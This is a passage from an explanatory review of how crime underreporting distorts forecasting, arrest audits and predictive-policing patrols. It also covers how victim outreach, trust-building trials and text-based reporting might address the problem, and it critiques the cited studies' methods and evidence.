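Both branches also use data from the eight nearest tracts. During training, the network multiplies the two outputs and adjusts both branches to bring the product closer to the number of recorded crimes. Wu and Frias-Martinez use only the crime branch to make forecasts. They classify a tract as a predicted hot spot if its predicted crime is above the city's average.

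They trained the network on data from the first seven months of 2020, tested it on the last five, and compared it with an otherwise similar network that had no reporting branch. The table shows the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted hot spots that were correct with the share of actual hot spots the network found.

| F1 score | Property crime, uncorrected | Property crime, corrected | Violent crime, uncorrected | Violent crime, corrected |
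|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.576 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.151 |
| Baltimore | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.410 | 0.366 |
| Chicago | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| Minneapolis | 0.543 | 0.444 | 0.331 | 0.287 |

Accuracy fell in seven of the eight comparisons, but fairness usually improved. Wu and Frias-Martinez compared Black, Latino and Asian residents with White residents on four measures in each city, which makes 48 settings for each type of crime. They counted an improvement when the gap between the groups shrank by more than 5%. This happened in 69% of settings for property crime and 85% for violent crime.

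These gains probably do not come from correcting for underreporting, because the network can fit the data without learning the reporting rate. Training compares only the product of the branches with the records, so the identification problem returns. Suppose victims in two tracts report 40% of crimes. The poorer tract has 100 crimes and the richer one 50, so the police record 40 and 20. The network could match these records with the correct crime counts and reporting rates, but it could match them equally well by predicting 50 crimes in both tracts and reporting rates of 80% and 40%. Dropping the reporting branch would then make the tracts appear to have equal crime, although the poorer one has twice as much.

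Another limitation of the design is that the crime branch receives no data on poverty or any other predictor of reporting. If two tracts and their surrounding tracts have the same recorded crime and the same movements of people, the crime branch must predict the same number of crimes for both. But if each tract has 20 reports and their reporting rates are 20% and 50%, the true numbers of crimes are 100 and 40. The final forecast cannot correct for this difference, even if the reporting branch has learned both rates exactly.

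The fairness measures don't test the correction either. Three of them compare the predictions with recorded crime: the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and the ratio of predicted to recorded hot spots, weighted by the residents of each group. A correct prediction of crime in a tract where victims didn't report it would count as a false positive. The fourth measure, statistical parity, compares the shares of each group living in predicted hot spots, whether or not any crime happens there. A network could score better on it by moving predictions at random from Black neighborhoods to White ones.

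Wu and Frias-Martinez report that the corrected network placed fewer Black, Latino and Asian residents in predicted hot spots. If crime in disadvantaged areas goes unreported more often, as they suppose, a correction should instead raise the estimates for those areas. A more likely explanation is that the reporting branch absorbed some of the association between poverty and recorded crime, and dropping the branch removed that part from the forecast. Leaving out the phone data also produced much of the same reduction. Compared with an uncorrected network that used only past crime, the corrected one was fairer in just 58% of settings for property crime and 54% for violent crime.

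The lower F1 scores are equally inconclusive, as Wu and Frias-Martinez point out, because even a perfect correction would match recorded crime less well. Testing the network would require data with a known true number of crimes, such as the simulation of Bogotá that other researchers used to test a simpler rescaling of reports.

### Auditing arrests

Estimates of unreported crime can also help evaluate the police. Arrest rates usually include only crimes known to police, so they overstate an offender's chance of being caught. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* corrects for this using about 3.3 million violent incidents recorded in 16 states between 2006 and 2015. It weights each record by the number of crimes it represents, using reporting probabilities from a model trained on 11,145 incidents in the national survey.

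Weighting each incident separately matters because the two sources contain different mixes of crimes. The victim knew the offender in about 60% of the aggravated assaults in the survey but 85% of those in the police records, so a single reporting rate for all aggravated assaults could be misleading. The table shows the results by the race of the offender.

| Percent | Black offenders | White offenders |
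|---|---|---|
| **Crimes that police learn of** | | |
| Robbery | 55 | 51 |
| Aggravated assault | 63 | 60 |
| Simple assault | 47 | 45 |
| **Known crimes that lead to arrest** | | |
| Robbery | 17 | 33 |
| Aggravated assault | 40 | 56 |
| Simple assault | 38 | 50 |
| **All crimes that lead to arrest** | | |
| Robbery | 9 | 17 |
| Aggravated assault | 25 | 34 |
| Simple assault | 18 | 22 |

The study's estimates for sex offenses are too uncertain to be useful. For all the violent crimes combined, the correction lowers the arrest rate from 49% to 21% for White offenders and from 37% to 17% for Black offenders. It changes the comparison between the groups much less, because police learn of similar shares of both groups' crimes (44% and 48%). After the researchers also controlled for features such as injuries and the victim's relationship to the offender, the racial difference nearly disappeared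 for assaults. For robbery, the odds of arrest remained 23% higher for White offenders.

Before any controls, the two groups would have equal arrest rates if police learned of 1.32 times as large a share of Black offenders' crimes as of White offenders' crimes (49 / 37 = 1.32). The estimated ratio is 1.09. If the figure for White offenders is right, the figure for Black offenders would have to be 58% instead of 48% to overturn the overall comparison. Both figures have standard errors of about five points, so sampling alone is unlikely to produce an error that large, though a badly specified model could.

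The audit assumes that victims in the survey and victims in the police records are equally likely to report the same kind of crime. It also assumes that reporting does not otherwise vary by town or police agency, and that police record every crime they learn of. If officers leave some out, the true arrest rates are even lower than the audit estimates. These assumptions are easier to defend for large groups of offenders across 16 states, where local errors may partly cancel out, than for individual neighborhoods. Comparing arrests per crime in two precincts would require a reporting rate for each, which the public survey data cannot provide.

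## The case for assigning patrols by corrected crime estimates

Corrected crime estimates are uncertain, but police might still do better with them than with raw records. The argument for sending patrols to the places with the highest corrected estimates has four premises:

1. Police send patrols to the places with the most recorded crime.
2. Reporting rates differ enough between places to send some of those patrols to the wrong ones.
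3. Analysts can estimate the differences well enough to find the right places.
4. Patrols sent to those places do more good than harm.

### What patrol forecasts are built on

Forecasting software relies heavily on police records. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, describes how an American jurisdiction of over a million people used PredPol, one of the first commercial systems. PredPol divided the jurisdiction into boxes 500 feet on a side and, for every shift, gave officers the 24 boxes with the highest predicted risk in each police district. It calculated the risk from past aggravated assaults, car break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies and calls about shots fired. The jurisdiction added burglaries of homes and businesses in November 2019. Officers visited the boxes between calls for service. Those calls also came from people who chose to contact the police, so reporting influenced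 where officers went during the rest of the shift too.

Vendors have presented their reliance on victims' reports as a safeguard. When critics showed that forecasts trained on drug arrests would concentrate police in minority neighborhoods, PredPol replied that it used no arrests, drug offenses or traffic citations. The makers of HunchLab, another system, said their crime data came from victims. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested whether forecasts based only on victims' reports could still misdirect patrols.

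### A simulated Bogotá

Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents twice a year about crime victimization and has published some results for each of the city's 19 urban districts. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of those victims who had reported it ranged from 13% to 33%.

The survey does not give the exact locations of unreported crimes, so Akpinar and colleagues simulated them. They generated six years of crimes across the city and deleted some at random until each district had the number implied by its population (divided by 40 to save computing time) and victimization rate. From this dataset of all crimes, they made a second dataset of reported crimes by randomly keeping the share that victims in each district report.

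They trained the same kind of model on each dataset. It was a self-exciting point process, which they believe is similar to the one PredPol used. The model treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes. Some crimes occur independently, at a background rate that varies from place to place, and every crime temporarily raises the risk of further crimes nearby, as when burglars return to a street. The intensity, or expected rate of crime at location (x, y) and time t, is

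λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − tₖ, x − xₖ, y − yₖ)

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum covers every earlier crime k, which happened at time tₖ and location (xₖ, yₖ). The function g gives the added risk from each of those crimes:

g(t, x, y) = θω exp(−ωt) exp(−x²/2σₓ²) exp(−y²/2σᵧ²)

The added risk is greatest immediately after a crime and at the same spot. It fades with time at a rate set by ω and with distance at a rate set by σₓ and σᵧ. Its overall size is set by θ. Adding up the intensity over an area gives the expected number of crimes there.

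Akpinar and colleagues trained each model on 1,500 days of crimes and forecast crime for a further 189 days. For each forecast day, they labeled the 50 one-kilometer-square cells with the most predicted crime as hot spots, which covered about 5.7% of the city's area. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district. The model trained on reported crimes predicted, on average, only 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén, which has the lowest reporting rate, and 126.1% in Kennedy, or about 3.3 too many. This happens because, according to the survey, Kennedy has about 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén, but its victims make about 3.4 times as many reports.

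The table shows how much crime a cell needed to become a hot spot when the model used only reported crimes. The last column gives the true expected number of crimes per day in the hot spot with the least crime, averaged over days and simulations.

| District | Population | Victims in six months | Reporting rate | Least crime in a selected cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 374,246 | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
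| Usaquén | 501,999 | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 258,287 | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 1,088,443 | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be selected. Kennedy's reporting rate is only 1.9 times Rafael Uribe Uribe's, so reporting rates can't explain the whole gap. One likely reason for the rest is that the measure depends only on the selected cell with the least crime each day. The model selected nearly half of Kennedy on an average day, which gave cells with little crime there many opportunities to be selected after a random run of reports.

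The bias does not depend on this particular model. Akpinar and colleagues found similar disparities with a moving average that gives more weight to recent crimes in each cell. The setting is also realistic. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos, 2018) presents a self-exciting point process built for Bogotá and partial results from using it in the field.

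Correcting the forecasts would not necessarily move patrols toward poorer districts. With a fixed number of patrols in Bogotá, it would take some from Kennedy, which is mostly working and lower class, and add some to Usaquén, one of the city's wealthiest districts.

The simulation treats the survey's reporting rates as exact, although they come from small samples. If the 10,000 interviews were spread evenly, each district had about 530 respondents, of whom roughly 65 were victims. A reporting rate based on 65 people has a standard error of about five percentage points. The 19 published rates have a standard deviation of six points, so sampling error could account for most of the differences between districts. The simulation shows that differences of this size would misdirect patrols, but the true differences in Bogotá may be much smaller. Combining several rounds of the survey would give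 more precise estimates.

### Why correct district totals can hide wrong locations

Akpinar and colleagues also tried a simple correction. They divided the predicted crime in each cell by its district's reporting rate (0.13 in Usaquén and 0.28 in Kennedy) and selected the top 50 cells again. This brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number in most of the districts they examined, but it often selected the wrong cells within a district. In Usaquén, cells with too little crime now qualified as hot spots. In Engativá, the amount of crime needed to qualify was further from the correct level than before.

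The correction divides the report count of every cell in a district by the same reporting rate, so it cannot change the cells' order. Suppose a district has a 20% reporting rate, and two of its cells have 10 crimes and 5 crimes. Victims in the cell with 5 crimes will make more reports about 16% of the time, and the two cells will tie about 22% of the time. The correction multiplies both report counts by five, so it leaves a wrong order or a tie unchanged.

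Correcting for underreporting also magnifies chance differences in the number of reports, most of all where reporting is lowest. An extra report adds about eight crimes to the estimate for a cell in Usaquén, but only three in Antonio Nariño, where the reporting rate is 33%. Cells in Usaquén that happen to have a few extra reports can therefore receive patrols ahead of cells elsewhere that have more crime.

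Akpinar and colleagues conclude that an accurate correction would need a reporting rate for each cell, and therefore separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. But in their simulation, every crime in a district had the same chance of being reported, so even perfect local surveys would have produced the rates the simulation already used. The errors must therefore come from chance and from the forecasting model. In a real city, reporting would also vary within districts. Local surveys could help correct for that variation, but not for errors due to chance.

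Another difficulty is that the survey groups victims by where they live, while police records show where crimes happen. If a resident of Bosa has a phone stolen in Chapinero, the resident's survey answer counts toward Bosa's reporting rate, but the police record the theft in Chapinero. The simulation avoids this problem by assuming that every crime happens in the victim's home district.

### Later attempts to correct the Bogotá forecasts

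*Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (Das, Banerjee and Sun, 2025) builds underreporting into the model. The method simulates crimes, deletes some according to the district reporting rates, and trains a neural network to distinguish the remaining crimes from the reported ones. It adjusts the model to make them harder to distinguish. In 27 versions of the simulated city, the method identified an average of about 7.5 of the top 10 hot spots.

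However, these were hot spots of reported crime, because Das and colleagues deleted the unreported crimes from both the true and the estimated forecasts before comparing them. Patrols sent to these places would still neglect districts where people seldom report crime. The fitted model could also forecast all crime, but the researchers did not test how well it ranks places by total crime. The test was also fairly easy, because they supplied the reporting rates and the geographic pattern of background crime. The method estimated only four numbers for the whole city, and those numbers probably have little effect on which cells rank highest.

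Das and colleagues also note that Akpinar and colleagues' simulation settings do not appear to be based on evidence about real crime. With those settings, each crime triggers an average of 0.94 others (θ × 2πσₓσᵧ, or 15 × 2π × 0.1²). About 94% of the simulated crimes are therefore follow-on crimes, and hot spots can shift quickly. If hot spots in a real city are more stable, analysts could combine reports over a longer period to reduce chance errors, and dividing by district rates might work better than it did in the simulation.

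In *Modelling underreported spatio-temporal crime events*, Riascos Villegas, Ñungo and colleagues (2023) proposed using patrols to measure underreporting. Each day, police visit up to 10% of the city's cells. The method assumes that police learn of every crime in the cells they visit, but only of reported crimes in the others. If a cell averages five crimes on days when police visit and one report on other days, its estimated reporting rate is 20%.

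An algorithm chooses which cells to visit. It gives each cell a score that combines its estimated crime with a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated crime + √(3 ln t / 2T)

Here t is the number of days since the start and T is the number of days police have visited the cell. The bonus is larger for cells with few visits, so police return to places that looked quiet instead of relying on early estimates. They still spend most of their time in places with a lot of crime, because the aim is also to observe as many crimes as possible.

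Riascos Villegas and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. For one, they merged Bogotá's official crime records with reports to its emergency line and treated the total as all crime. For the other, they simulated crimes and applied the 2014 survey's reporting rates. The estimates moved toward the assumed true values in both tests. With the merged records, the error in a measure of reporting was below 0.2 in almost all cells after 1,000 daily rounds, or nearly three years. This is not very precise, since the average reporting rate in the 2014 survey was 0.23. Neither test involved real patrols or a count of crimes that nobody had reported, which tests of the other correction methods also lacked.

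The method also assumes that police see every crime in the cells they visit. Without this assumption, the identification problem would return. Riascos Villegas and colleagues call the assumption implausible. An officer patrolling a square kilometer will miss most of what happens indoors, so the researchers describe their estimates as a lower bound that covers only crimes police could observe.

### Trials of prediction-led patrols

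Several studies have tested patrols guided by forecasts of recorded crime. None appears to have compared them with patrols guided by corrected estimates, so the evidence for the fourth premise is indirect.

The most favorable results come from Pittsburgh, where Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill ran a controlled experiment on serious violent crime. According to Akpinar and colleagues, patrols reduced such crime by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, with no sign that it moved to nearby areas. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so their presence seems to have deterred crime. A simple moving average captured more crime on average than the more complex models, including self-exciting point processes.

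*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared forecasts from a self-exciting point process model with predictions by police crime analysts in Los Angeles. The trial measured burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews such studies, reports that patrols following the model's forecasts led to 7.4% less crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out in *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

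In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of the research organization RAND studied a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. Officers in three police districts received maps of blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime, while officers in three other districts used conventional maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime funding for extra patrols. The researchers found no statistical evidence that the predictions reduced crime more than conventional maps did.

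The trial had only six districts, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Officers also cut the hours they spent on the predicted blocks by more than 60% during the trial. In the first four months, property crime in the two districts that made the most effort fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts, but the improvement did not last. Those two districts also used a different patrol strategy, so better predictions may not have caused the drop.

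Jabri's study gives the most detailed evidence on what happens in the places that software selects. When the jurisdiction added burglary to PredPol's calculations, some boxes that it would have selected before no longer appeared on officers' maps. PredPol continued to calculate the old selections, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with similar boxes that were missing from their maps. Telling officers to patrol a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. Each police district had 24 boxes per shift, so this is roughly one fewer crime per district every 14 shifts. Jabri found no evidence that the crimes moved to surrounding boxes.

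The patrols also increased racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, the disparity grew because police arrested fewer White people. For traffic incidents, there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people increased. An earlier study by researchers affiliated with PredPol found more arrests at predicted locations, but no more arrests per crime than elsewhere. If that comparison used recorded crime, unequal reporting could have affected it too.

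These studies are evidence that patrols can prevent some crime where police already record a lot of it. Patrols may work differently where people rarely call the police. All the results also depend on recorded crime, which would fall if patrols made residents less willing to report, even if actual crime did not. Riascos Villegas and colleagues mention this possibility, and Xie and Baumer's review describes evidence that police stops can discourage later reporting. Patrols also raise recorded crime when they discover incidents themselves. A victimization survey in the patrolled areas before and after a trial could help separate these effects from a real change in crime.

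### Which crimes patrols can deter

The best reason to consider unreported crime when assigning patrols is that preventing a crime helps the potential victim whether or not that person would have called the police. If a patrol prevents the same share of crime wherever it goes, then in the Bogotá simulation it would prevent about 2.7 times as many crimes in a Rafael Uribe Uribe cell that narrowly missed qualifying for a patrol as in a Kennedy cell that barely qualified.

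But patrols prevent a larger share of some kinds of crime than of others. They deter people mainly by making them think an officer is more likely to see and catch them. This is plausible for robbery, car theft, break-ins and fights in the street, but much less so for violence inside a home, where the offender is often a partner or relative and officers driving past see nothing.

Sexual violence was among the least reported crimes in the American survey for 2024, although the estimate of its reporting rate is unreliable. Domestic violence is also often hidden, but the survey provides no evidence that victims report it less than other violence. The Shreveport and Los Angeles trials covered only property crime. PredPol's forecasts in Jabri's study included aggravated assault, some of which is domestic, but an overall drop in serious violence does not show that patrols prevented violence at home.

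Adding these crimes to a patrol map could therefore make it worse. Suppose one neighborhood has 20 street robberies and 40 sexual assaults in homes, while another has 30 robberies and 10 such assaults. Police using a perfectly corrected total would send the patrol to the first neighborhood, which has 60 crimes against 40. If patrols prevent 10% of robberies and none of the assaults, the patrol would prevent two crimes there but three in the second neighborhood. Police would do better to estimate each offense separately and give weight only to those that patrols can deter.

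That would give the correction a smaller role. Patrols may well deter car theft and burglary, but in the American survey the reporting rates for both differ little between cities, suburbs and rural areas. Unless reporting varies much more between neighborhoods within a city, correcting for it would barely change where police patrol for these crimes. The correction could matter more for theft from parked cars, because victims report thefts other than car theft less often, and their reporting rate varies more with where they live.

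## Directing victim services and outreach to places where people do not report

A city or charity can treat a low estimated reporting rate as a sign that victims are going without help, and respond with counselors, interpreters or easier ways to report. These services can help victims of violence inside homes, which patrols do little to prevent. Mistakes usually do less harm here than with patrols, because an advocate sent to a district with few victims wastes some time but does not stop or search anyone.

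The reporting rate alone is a poor guide to where the need is greatest. The number of crimes that police never hear about from the public also depends on how much crime there is:

unreported crimes = all crimes × (1 − reporting rate)

In the earlier example, district A had 100 crimes and a reporting rate of 20%, which leaves 80 unreported. District B had 60 crimes and a rate of 50%, which leaves 30. Suppose district C has 10 crimes and a rate of 10%, which leaves 9. An agency that ranked districts by reporting rate would start with C because its rate is the lowest, but it would reach the fewest people there.

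Ranking places by unreported crimes avoids this mistake but relies on a corrected crime estimate and so inherits its errors. The ranking also leaves out the many victims who report a crime and still get no help. In the United States, far more victims of serious violence report it than reach a victim service agency.

### Matching the measure to the reason for silence

To choose which services to offer, an agency needs to know why residents do not report crimes, not only how many are reported. Two districts may both have a reporting rate of 20%, one because many residents do not speak the language of the police and the other because a gang punishes people who call the police. Interpreters would help in the first district but would not protect residents of the second from the gang.

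| Reason for not reporting | Measure that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The victim does not know where to report | Publicity and a single point of contact |
| The victim cannot easily speak to a dispatcher | Interpreters and text-based reporting |
| The victim fears reprisal | Anonymous or third-party reporting, witness protection |
| The victim feels shame or fears reliving the crime | Counseling, and an advocate who stays with the victim |
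| The victim expects police to be unfair or unhelpful | Better treatment by officers and better investigations |
| The victim sees the matter as private or does not want the offender punished | Support that does not require a report |

Lack of information is probably the easiest of these reasons for not reporting to fix. Distrust is harder, because publicity cannot help if the police treat victims badly. National survey data cannot show why people in a particular district do not report crime, so an agency would have to ask residents or local organizations.

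### Timing services with public data

Klemmer and colleagues suggest that organizations supporting rape survivors use public crime records to decide where and when to offer counseling and educational campaigns. Community groups could do this without access to confidential police files. Early help matters because survivors who seek support within a day tend to respond better to treatment, and a medical examination within that time provides the best forensic evidence, although traces of DNA last about a week.

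A map of crime would be a poor guide to where victim services are needed. In New York, the median delay in reporting rape was not correlated with the amount of crime in a police district, and in Los Angeles the correlation was weak and negative. The median delay for other crimes was no more than a day in every district, so it would not show where services are needed either.

Public records are also an unreliable basis for choosing individual districts. In Los Angeles, the median reporting delay was 19 days longer in a district at the 90th percentile than in one at the 10th, a larger gap than chance would explain. But the data cover an average of only 22 rapes per district over six years, so a few unusual cases may explain the long median delays in many districts.

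The evidence on timing is even weaker. Reporting delays were especially long for rapes dated to Valentine's Day, Halloween and Thanksgiving, but this could also be because police enter approximate dates for late reports. For example, officers may record "around Thanksgiving" as Thanksgiving Day.

Age is a better basis for outreach, because survivors under 18 waited longer to report in both cities. A program in schools could reach many of them without having to identify the right neighborhood or week.

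### Does more trust lead to more reports?

Many outreach programs try to increase trust in the police, on the assumption that people who trust officers will report more crime. *Building Trust in State Actors* (Abril, Norza and colleagues, 2023) tested one such program with the Colombian National Police. The program trained officers in procedural justice, which means treating people fairly and respectfully, letting them speak and explaining decisions.

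The researchers randomly assigned 345 police beats in five cities to three groups. In two groups, commanders reminded officers of these principles over six weeks in 2022 and told them to talk to residents more often on one selected block. Officers in one of these groups also received daily messages, which made no detectable difference. The third group continued policing as usual. Interviewers then surveyed 2,097 residents of the selected blocks. The table combines both trained groups and scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most favorable.

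| Outcome | Without training | Effect of training | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the police | 0.562 | +0.039 | 0.010 |
| Support for a new tax to improve policing | 0.469 | +0.036 | 0.015 |
| Perceived fairness of treatment | 0.581 | +0.016 | 0.008 |
| Own interest in reporting | 0.597 | −0.010 | 0.017 |
| Other people's interest in reporting | 0.520 | −0.014 | 0.015 |

Trust rose by 7%, and by more in beats with more violent crime, which is encouraging for programs that choose areas by need. Support for the tax, which Abril and colleagues treat as a sign of willingness to cooperate with police, also rose. But interest in reporting, the form of cooperation that matters most here, did not. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on interest in reporting runs from about −0.043 to +0.023, so the training is unlikely to have raised it by more than 4% of its starting level.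 Six weeks may be too short to change how people respond to crime.

The trial included too few actual victims to show whether they reported more. About 9% of respondents, or roughly 200 people across all the groups, had been victims. An estimated difference in reporting rates between the trained and untrained beats would therefore have a standard error of about six percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed even a rise from 20% to 30%. The estimated effects on recorded crime were also too uncertain to be informative.

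### Meetings that attract people who already trust the police

Community policing tries to build trust through regular contact between officers and residents, for instance at public meetings. In *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime*, Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021) coordinated experiments in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda that randomly assigned areas to locally designed programs or to a control group. They report that the programs reached about 9 million people. Across the six sites, the programs did not improve trust or cooperation or reduce crime. Kuipers, in *The Effects of Community Policing on Trust in Police and Crime*, a brief on the experiments, notes that police adopted the programs inconsistently. The results are therefore better evidence of what police forces deliver in practice than of what a well-run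 program could achieve.

Most of the activities planned for the Colombian experiment took place. *Preaching to the Choir*, by Hanson, Kronick and Slough, describes how police in Medellín held 519 meetings in about half of 347 police beats. The organizers delivered 350 invitations in each neighborhood of about 400 households, and 8% of adults attended. At one meeting, officers handed out stickers with their phone numbers and residents hugged them. At another, a community leader accused the officers of corruption. Overall, the meetings had no detectable effect on trust or crime reporting.

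Hanson and colleagues think one reason is that people who already trusted the police were more likely to attend, and these people had the least room to become more trusting. The table compares attendance among the most and least trusting people in the areas that held meetings.

| Country | Least trusting (%) | Most trusting (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 25.1 | 37.9 | 12.8 | 10.2 |
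| Uganda | 28.6 | 38.6 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Colombia | 8.4 | 18.4 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Philippines | 9.7 | 17.9 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Pakistan | 5.8 | 3.7 | −2.1 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 16.7 | 6.8 | −9.8 | 9.1 |

The pattern is clear only in Colombia. The Liberian figures compare whole communities, and those for Uganda and the Philippines use trust measured after the meetings, so the meetings could have affected it. Latin American surveys provide broader support. In 106 of 115 surveys, people who trusted their city government most were more likely to attend its meetings than those who trusted it least.

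Who attended the meetings probably explains only a small part of the result in Medellín, and low turnout matters much more. Hanson and colleagues built a simple model in which every meeting gives the best possible impression of the police. If half of those invited attend, regardless of their prior trust, average trust rises by 0.38 on a scale from 1 to 4. If attendance depends on trust as strongly as it did in Medellín, the rise is 0.31. But with attendance of 8%, the same model implies a rise of only about 0.06, even when trust has no influence on who comes.

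Less than 1% of the variation in trust in Medellín was between neighborhoods, and the rest was between people in the same neighborhood. The residents who most need persuading may therefore live near the police's strongest supporters, and holding meetings only in distrustful neighborhoods would not have solved the problem. Hanson and colleagues suggest inviting particular groups instead, such as young people or people who have had contact with the criminal justice system. Their finding does not rule out targeting other services by neighborhood, because reporting may vary more between neighborhoods than trust does.

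### Asking residents on the street

Officers can also go to residents instead of waiting for them to attend a meeting. *Building A Civic Tool for Community-Police Engagement to Adapt Neighborhood Policing* (Annapureddy, Droz and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, developed with police, city staff and charities in Riga, Latvia, that displays survey answers beside police incident records. The comparison might show, for example, that residents avoid a park with no recorded incidents. A district police chief can use it to move patrols, arrange community meetings or direct outreach to groups with little trust in the police.

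The designers divided the questions among three groups of interviewers. Patrol officers asked about feelings of insecurity, municipal coordinators asked about relations between neighbors, and charity volunteers asked about trust in the police, because residents might not answer an officer honestly on that subject. In the first trial, officers collected more than 100 responses, while the coordinators and volunteers collected only a few. The trial therefore produced few responses about trust in the police, the subject that most needed independent interviewers.

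Police later used the survey in another neighborhood, where two officers interviewed 100 people at a bus stop and a dog-walking area. They learned of problems that were missing from their records and took extra action to address fears about public transport at night. Officials and police said the conversations had improved trust, but the project did not measure trust before and after them.

The survey covers fear, trust and relations between neighbors, but it does not measure how often people report crimes. People may avoid a park because of unreported robberies or because it is dark. Adding questions about recent crimes and whether anyone told the police would help distinguish the two. People who distrust the police may refuse to talk to an officer on the street, so the survey could miss many of the same residents that the meetings in Medellín missed.

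### Reporting by text or through someone else

Text-based reporting may help people who cannot speak safely, are deaf or do not want to give their name. *Discovering the Hidden Facts of User-Dispatcher Interactions via Text-Based Reporting Systems* (Liu, Mayfield and Huang, 2022) studied more than 3,000 conversations from 2018 and 2019 on LiveSafe, an app that lets students and staff send messages to campus safety departments. Mayfield works for the company that makes the app.

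The researchers examined 69 reports of harassment, violence, theft and similar incidents in detail. Users sent 58% of them anonymously. The share was 89% for reports of attacks and 19% for reports of theft. Anonymous users tended to include more information in their first message, so anonymity need not make reports less useful. In 35% of cases, the person reporting was not the victim. One user described a man who had repeatedly grabbed a friend's shoulder. The dispatcher sent officers to look for the man and asked whether the friend would meet them, but she did not want to.

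Texting could also help people overcome language barriers. Software classified 17% of the messages as written in languages other than English, although it can misclassify short messages. Liu and colleagues also found that users replied more often and faster when dispatchers expressed concern for them, but dispatchers expressed less concern for people who reported anonymously or on behalf of someone else.

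These data do not show that the LiveSafe app increased reporting, because they include only people who used it, some of whom might otherwise have phoned the police. More than 200 colleges and universities have used LiveSafe since 2013, so researchers could compare reporting rates in student surveys before and after each school adopted it.

Evidence on specialist reporting is similarly limited. Klemmer and colleagues describe specially trained police units and partnerships between police and health organizations as promising, but do not estimate how much either increases reporting.

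### When more reports look like more crime

If an outreach program raises the reporting rate in a district with 100 crimes from 20% to 30%, the police will receive 30 reports instead of 20, a rise of 50%, even though crime has not increased. If crime fell by 10% at the same time, they would still receive 27 reports, 35% more than before the program. Crime would have to fall by a third for the number of reports to stay the same.

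A mayor who judged the program by police records might therefore conclude that it had increased crime and cancel it. Reporting delays could be just as misleading. If a campaign persuades people to report assaults from a year ago, the average delay will rise, even though more victims are coming forward.

A victimization survey can distinguish more reporting from more crime, but it has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of victims who report from 20% to 30%, researchers would need to interview about 290 victims before the program and 290 afterward. If 14% of residents had been victims in the past year, each round would require interviewing more than 2,000 residents of the area the program serves. The survey may cost more than a small outreach program.

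*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulates crime in Bolivia using 5,000 invented people whose characteristics match national survey data. In the 2025 household survey, 13.7% of respondents had been victims of crime in the previous year, and 16.9% of those victims had formally reported it. The simulation first determines whether a person suffers a crime and then, separately, whether the police receive a report. The probability of a report depends on trust in institutions, fair treatment by police and witness protection.

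The table shows results for three sets of policies, compared with no new policy.

| Policies | Change in victimization | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment, police oversight and witness protection | 0.0% | +19.1% |
| Targeted policing, street lighting and alcohol regulation | −17.4% | +0.5% |
| All types of policy combined | −17.9% | +13.5% |

Under the fair treatment policies, greater trust makes victims more likely to report, while the amount of crime stays the same. Someone who saw only the simulated police records could conclude that these policies had made crime worse.

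The simulation usefully illustrates this problem, but it is not evidence that fair treatment increases reporting, because Fernández Salguero built that link into the model. He also deliberately gave fair treatment little direct effect on crime. In Abril and colleagues' trial, trust rose but people's interest in reporting did not detectably change. The simulation's main results table also omits changes in reporting, so readers cannot tell how large the apparent rise in crime would be.

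Fernández Salguero also warns against paying communities for having fewer reported crimes. Residents could earn the money by discouraging victims from coming forward. Paying for more reports could instead reward an agency for pressing victims to report against their wishes.

### Victims with good reason to avoid the police

Some victims do not report crimes because doing so could make their situation worse. Outreach could endanger them if they can get help only through the police. Abril and colleagues interviewed residents privately in their homes because criminal groups might attack people they saw cooperating with police. In Medellín, police held no meetings in the neighborhoods where armed groups posed the greatest threat of reprisal. This precaution was sensible, but it left out some of the people with the strongest reasons not to report.

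The police may be the problem. Klemmer and colleagues cite a 2018 CNN investigation which found that American police had destroyed forensic evidence from rape cases that could still be prosecuted. They also cite research showing that some officers distrust rape survivors, especially those who report late, so a campaign that encourages survivors to report old assaults could send them to officers who are particularly likely to doubt them.

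Anonymous reporting may hide a victim's name from the police, but the offender may still guess who made the report if only the two of them knew about the crime. Publishing detailed crime locations to help charities plan their services could also make survivors easier to identify.

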